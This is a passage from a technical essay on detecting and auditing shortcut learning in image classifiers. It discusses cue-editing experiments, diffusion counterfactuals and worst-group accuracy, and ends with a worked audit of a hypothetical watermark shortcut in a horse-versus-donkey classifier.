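The real flagging rates probably differ greatly between the two indices. On the correctly classified ImageNet pictures, DINO's A-TSI had a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so few pictures can have exceeded the threshold of 1. An index that flags no pictures agrees with the noise test on every picture the test doesn't flag. DINO's agreement of 79.5 per cent, the highest of all, could therefore arise just because the noise test left about four-fifths of the pictures unflagged, in which case kappa would be zero.

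Noise also has more effect in larger regions. If the core covers a fifth of a picture, the noise outside it covers four times as many pixels as the noise inside, which pushes the index above 1 for small objects. M-TSI has the same bias for a different reason, so the two measures can agree simply because the object is small. Adding noise to equal areas inside and outside the core would remove this common cause of agreement.

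### Editing the cue and comparing groups

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts detection methods into four kinds, based on performance, perturbations, explanations and causal analysis. The pooled maps are an explanation-based method. Confirming a shortcut they suggest requires perturbing only the cue and comparing performance on images where the cue and the label disagree.

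An ordinary image editor is enough to alter a cue with clear edges. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers added symbols that correlated with the diagnosis to chest X-rays. A convolutional network trained on these images failed completely when they manipulated the symbols to mislead it, and further training on clean X-rays did not fix this. A model trained on X-rays paired with written text did better, but even after further training it still failed on almost half of the misleading images. Because the cue was strong and artificial, the results show what such an edit can reveal but don't measure how common the problem is in hospitals.

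Cues without clear edges need a generative model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures in small steps, so one can add some noise to a photograph and guide the model to rebuild it with or without the cue. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the picture as it might have looked if one thing had been different. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses this approach both to remove and to add shortcuts. Rebuilding can also change the texture or the object, so a useful control is to rebuild the same picture without altering the cue and subtract any change this causes in the classifier's answer.

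Counterfactual alignment edits a picture until one classifier's prediction changes, then runs a second classifier on the edited picture. If an edit that makes a pacemaker detector predict "no pacemaker" also lowers another model's confidence in heart failure, the two models respond to some of the same content. The edit can alter anything the detector has learned to associate with a pacemaker, so that content may not be the pacemaker itself, and the edited pictures need inspection.

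Comparing a model's accuracy across groups of images can test for a suspected shortcut without editing the images. If there are two labels and the cue is either present or absent, there are four groups. A model that relies on the cue should do badly in the two groups where the cue's presence or absence suggests the wrong label. The lowest of the four accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy.

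In the CheXpert experiment, the skewed training data had 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 in each of the other two groups. On test data with equal numbers of men and women for each diagnosis, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 65.6 per cent averaged over the two diagnoses, but only 25.9 per cent in its worst group. In that group, random guessing would give 50 per cent, and a model that relied only on sex would score zero. Test data with the same skew as the training data would have hidden the problem, because even complete failure in the two rare groups would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

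Achara and colleagues then tried to locate the cause by weakening features in the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and strengthening those in regions it linked to the diagnosis. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent, while scrambled maps left it at 21.1 on average, so the choice of regions clearly affected accuracy. On CheXpert, accuracy rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent. Scrambled maps averaged 21.2 with a standard deviation of 15, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell slightly with InceptionV3. The X-ray results are good evidence that the model used something related to sex, but they only weakly indicate where in the image it was.

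### Searching a transformer without a suspect

OSCAR starts with a suspected attribute, and a Segment Attribution Table needs names for its segments. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) describe a more automatic approach for transformers in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*. The method clusters the images, picks the cluster most likely to involve a shortcut, and extracts typical patches that the classifier focuses on. A vision-language model captions the patches, and a language model condenses the captions into one sentence naming the suspected cue.

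Like SpRAy, this method can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, but it also compares the content of patches, which SpRAy does not, and this should help when the cue moves. Kuhn and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays by adding a slightly rotated "L" or "R" marker in any of the four corners. The clusters were 100 per cent accurate on the X-rays, 91.6 per cent on ImageNet-W (ImageNet with an added watermark) and 76.0 per cent on ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. The group also checked 200 typical patches from the ISIC shortcut cluster by eye, and all contained the expected cue, a coloured bandage.

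To measure the harm, the researchers needed pictures of malignant tumours with bandages, the group in which the bandage misleads the model. They cut bandages out of unused training pictures and pasted them next to malignant tumours, with sizes, colours and positions like those in the training data. Others can do the same when their test set lacks the group that matters most.

Their results on CelebA should be read more cautiously. The method found many suspected shortcuts, including shirt collars as a sign of a man, in a transformer whose worst-group accuracy was above 90 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues used CelebA's labels to confirm that such features were spurious correlations. This shows that collars and men are correlated in the data, but only editing the collars would show how much the model's predictions depend on them. The high worst-group accuracy doesn't show this either, because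 it covers only the groups that someone thought to define.

### An audit of a hypothetical watermark

Suppose a vision transformer classifies photographs as horses or donkeys, and in several horse photographs the most influential token covers a picture agency's watermark in the bottom-right corner. The watermark appears on 20 per cent of the horse photographs in the training data and 1 per cent of the donkey photographs.

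1. Decide in advance what would matter, for example that the watermark turns at least 3 per cent of donkeys into "horse". The training data provide a reference point. For an ideal classifier that treats the watermark as independent of the animal, pasting it on raises the log-odds of "horse" by
$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.01}-\log\frac{0.80}{0.99}\approx 3.2.$$

2. Draw new test pictures at random, leaving out the ones that raised the suspicion. If the effect of removing the watermark has a standard deviation of $s$ across pictures, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a mean effect of $\delta$ at the usual 5 per cent level takes about $(2.8\,s/\delta)^2$ pictures. With $s=1$ and $\delta=0.2$ in log-odds, that is 196, so 200 watermarked horses are enough.

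3. In each of these, drop all the watermark's tokens together, then drop a block of the same shape from each of the other three corners as a control. Subtract the average fall in log-odds for the three corners from the fall for the watermark. This takes five runs per picture, or 1,000 in all.

4. Take 400 donkeys without a watermark that the model classifies correctly. Make one copy with the watermark and one with a scrambled mark of the same size, colour and transparency in the same place. The scrambled mark hides just as much of the picture, so it shows whether the model responds to this watermark in particular.

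5. Retrain the model five times on the original data, and five times on a version with the watermark on 20 per cent of both animals. Run the edited donkeys through all ten. If retraining is too expensive, the edits still show how the original model behaves, but not whether the uneven training data caused it.

6. Find every donkey in the test set that carries a real watermark. In 5,000 donkeys there should be about 50.

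The invented figures below show how to interpret the main patterns. The first column of numbers is the extra fall in log-odds from step 3, and the others give the share of donkey images whose prediction changes to "horse".

| Explanation | Extra fall | Watermark | Scrambled mark | Watermark, balanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut based on this watermark | 1.5 | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Shortcut based on any lettering | 1.5 | 24% | 20% | 1% |
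| Shortcut that the horse usually hides | 0 | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Any mark disturbs this kind of model | 0.3 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| No reliance | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows confirm a shortcut. Removal alone would not have revealed the one in the third row, because the horse is enough for the model to reach its answer in every ordinary horse picture. The fourth row describes a real weakness, but the model did not learn it from the uneven watermarks.

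A small observed effect is not enough to reject the suspicion. If the prediction changes for none of the 400 donkey pictures, the true rate is below about 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, well under the 3 per cent chosen in step 1. If the prediction changes for eight pictures only with the watermark and for two only with the scrambled mark, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time. That result neither confirms nor rejects the suspicion, so the audit needs more pictures.

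In the first row, a model that is 95 per cent accurate on clean donkeys would be about 72 per cent accurate on watermarked ones. This drop would barely affect the result of an ordinary test, because watermarks on 1 per cent of donkeys lower the accuracy for all donkeys by only 0.2 percentage points. The last check is the model's accuracy on the 50 donkeys with real watermarks, which should also be near 72 per cent, with a standard error of 6 points. If it is 95 per cent instead, the pasted watermarks probably differ from the real ones in some way that the model detects, and the edits need correcting before anyone reports a shortcut.
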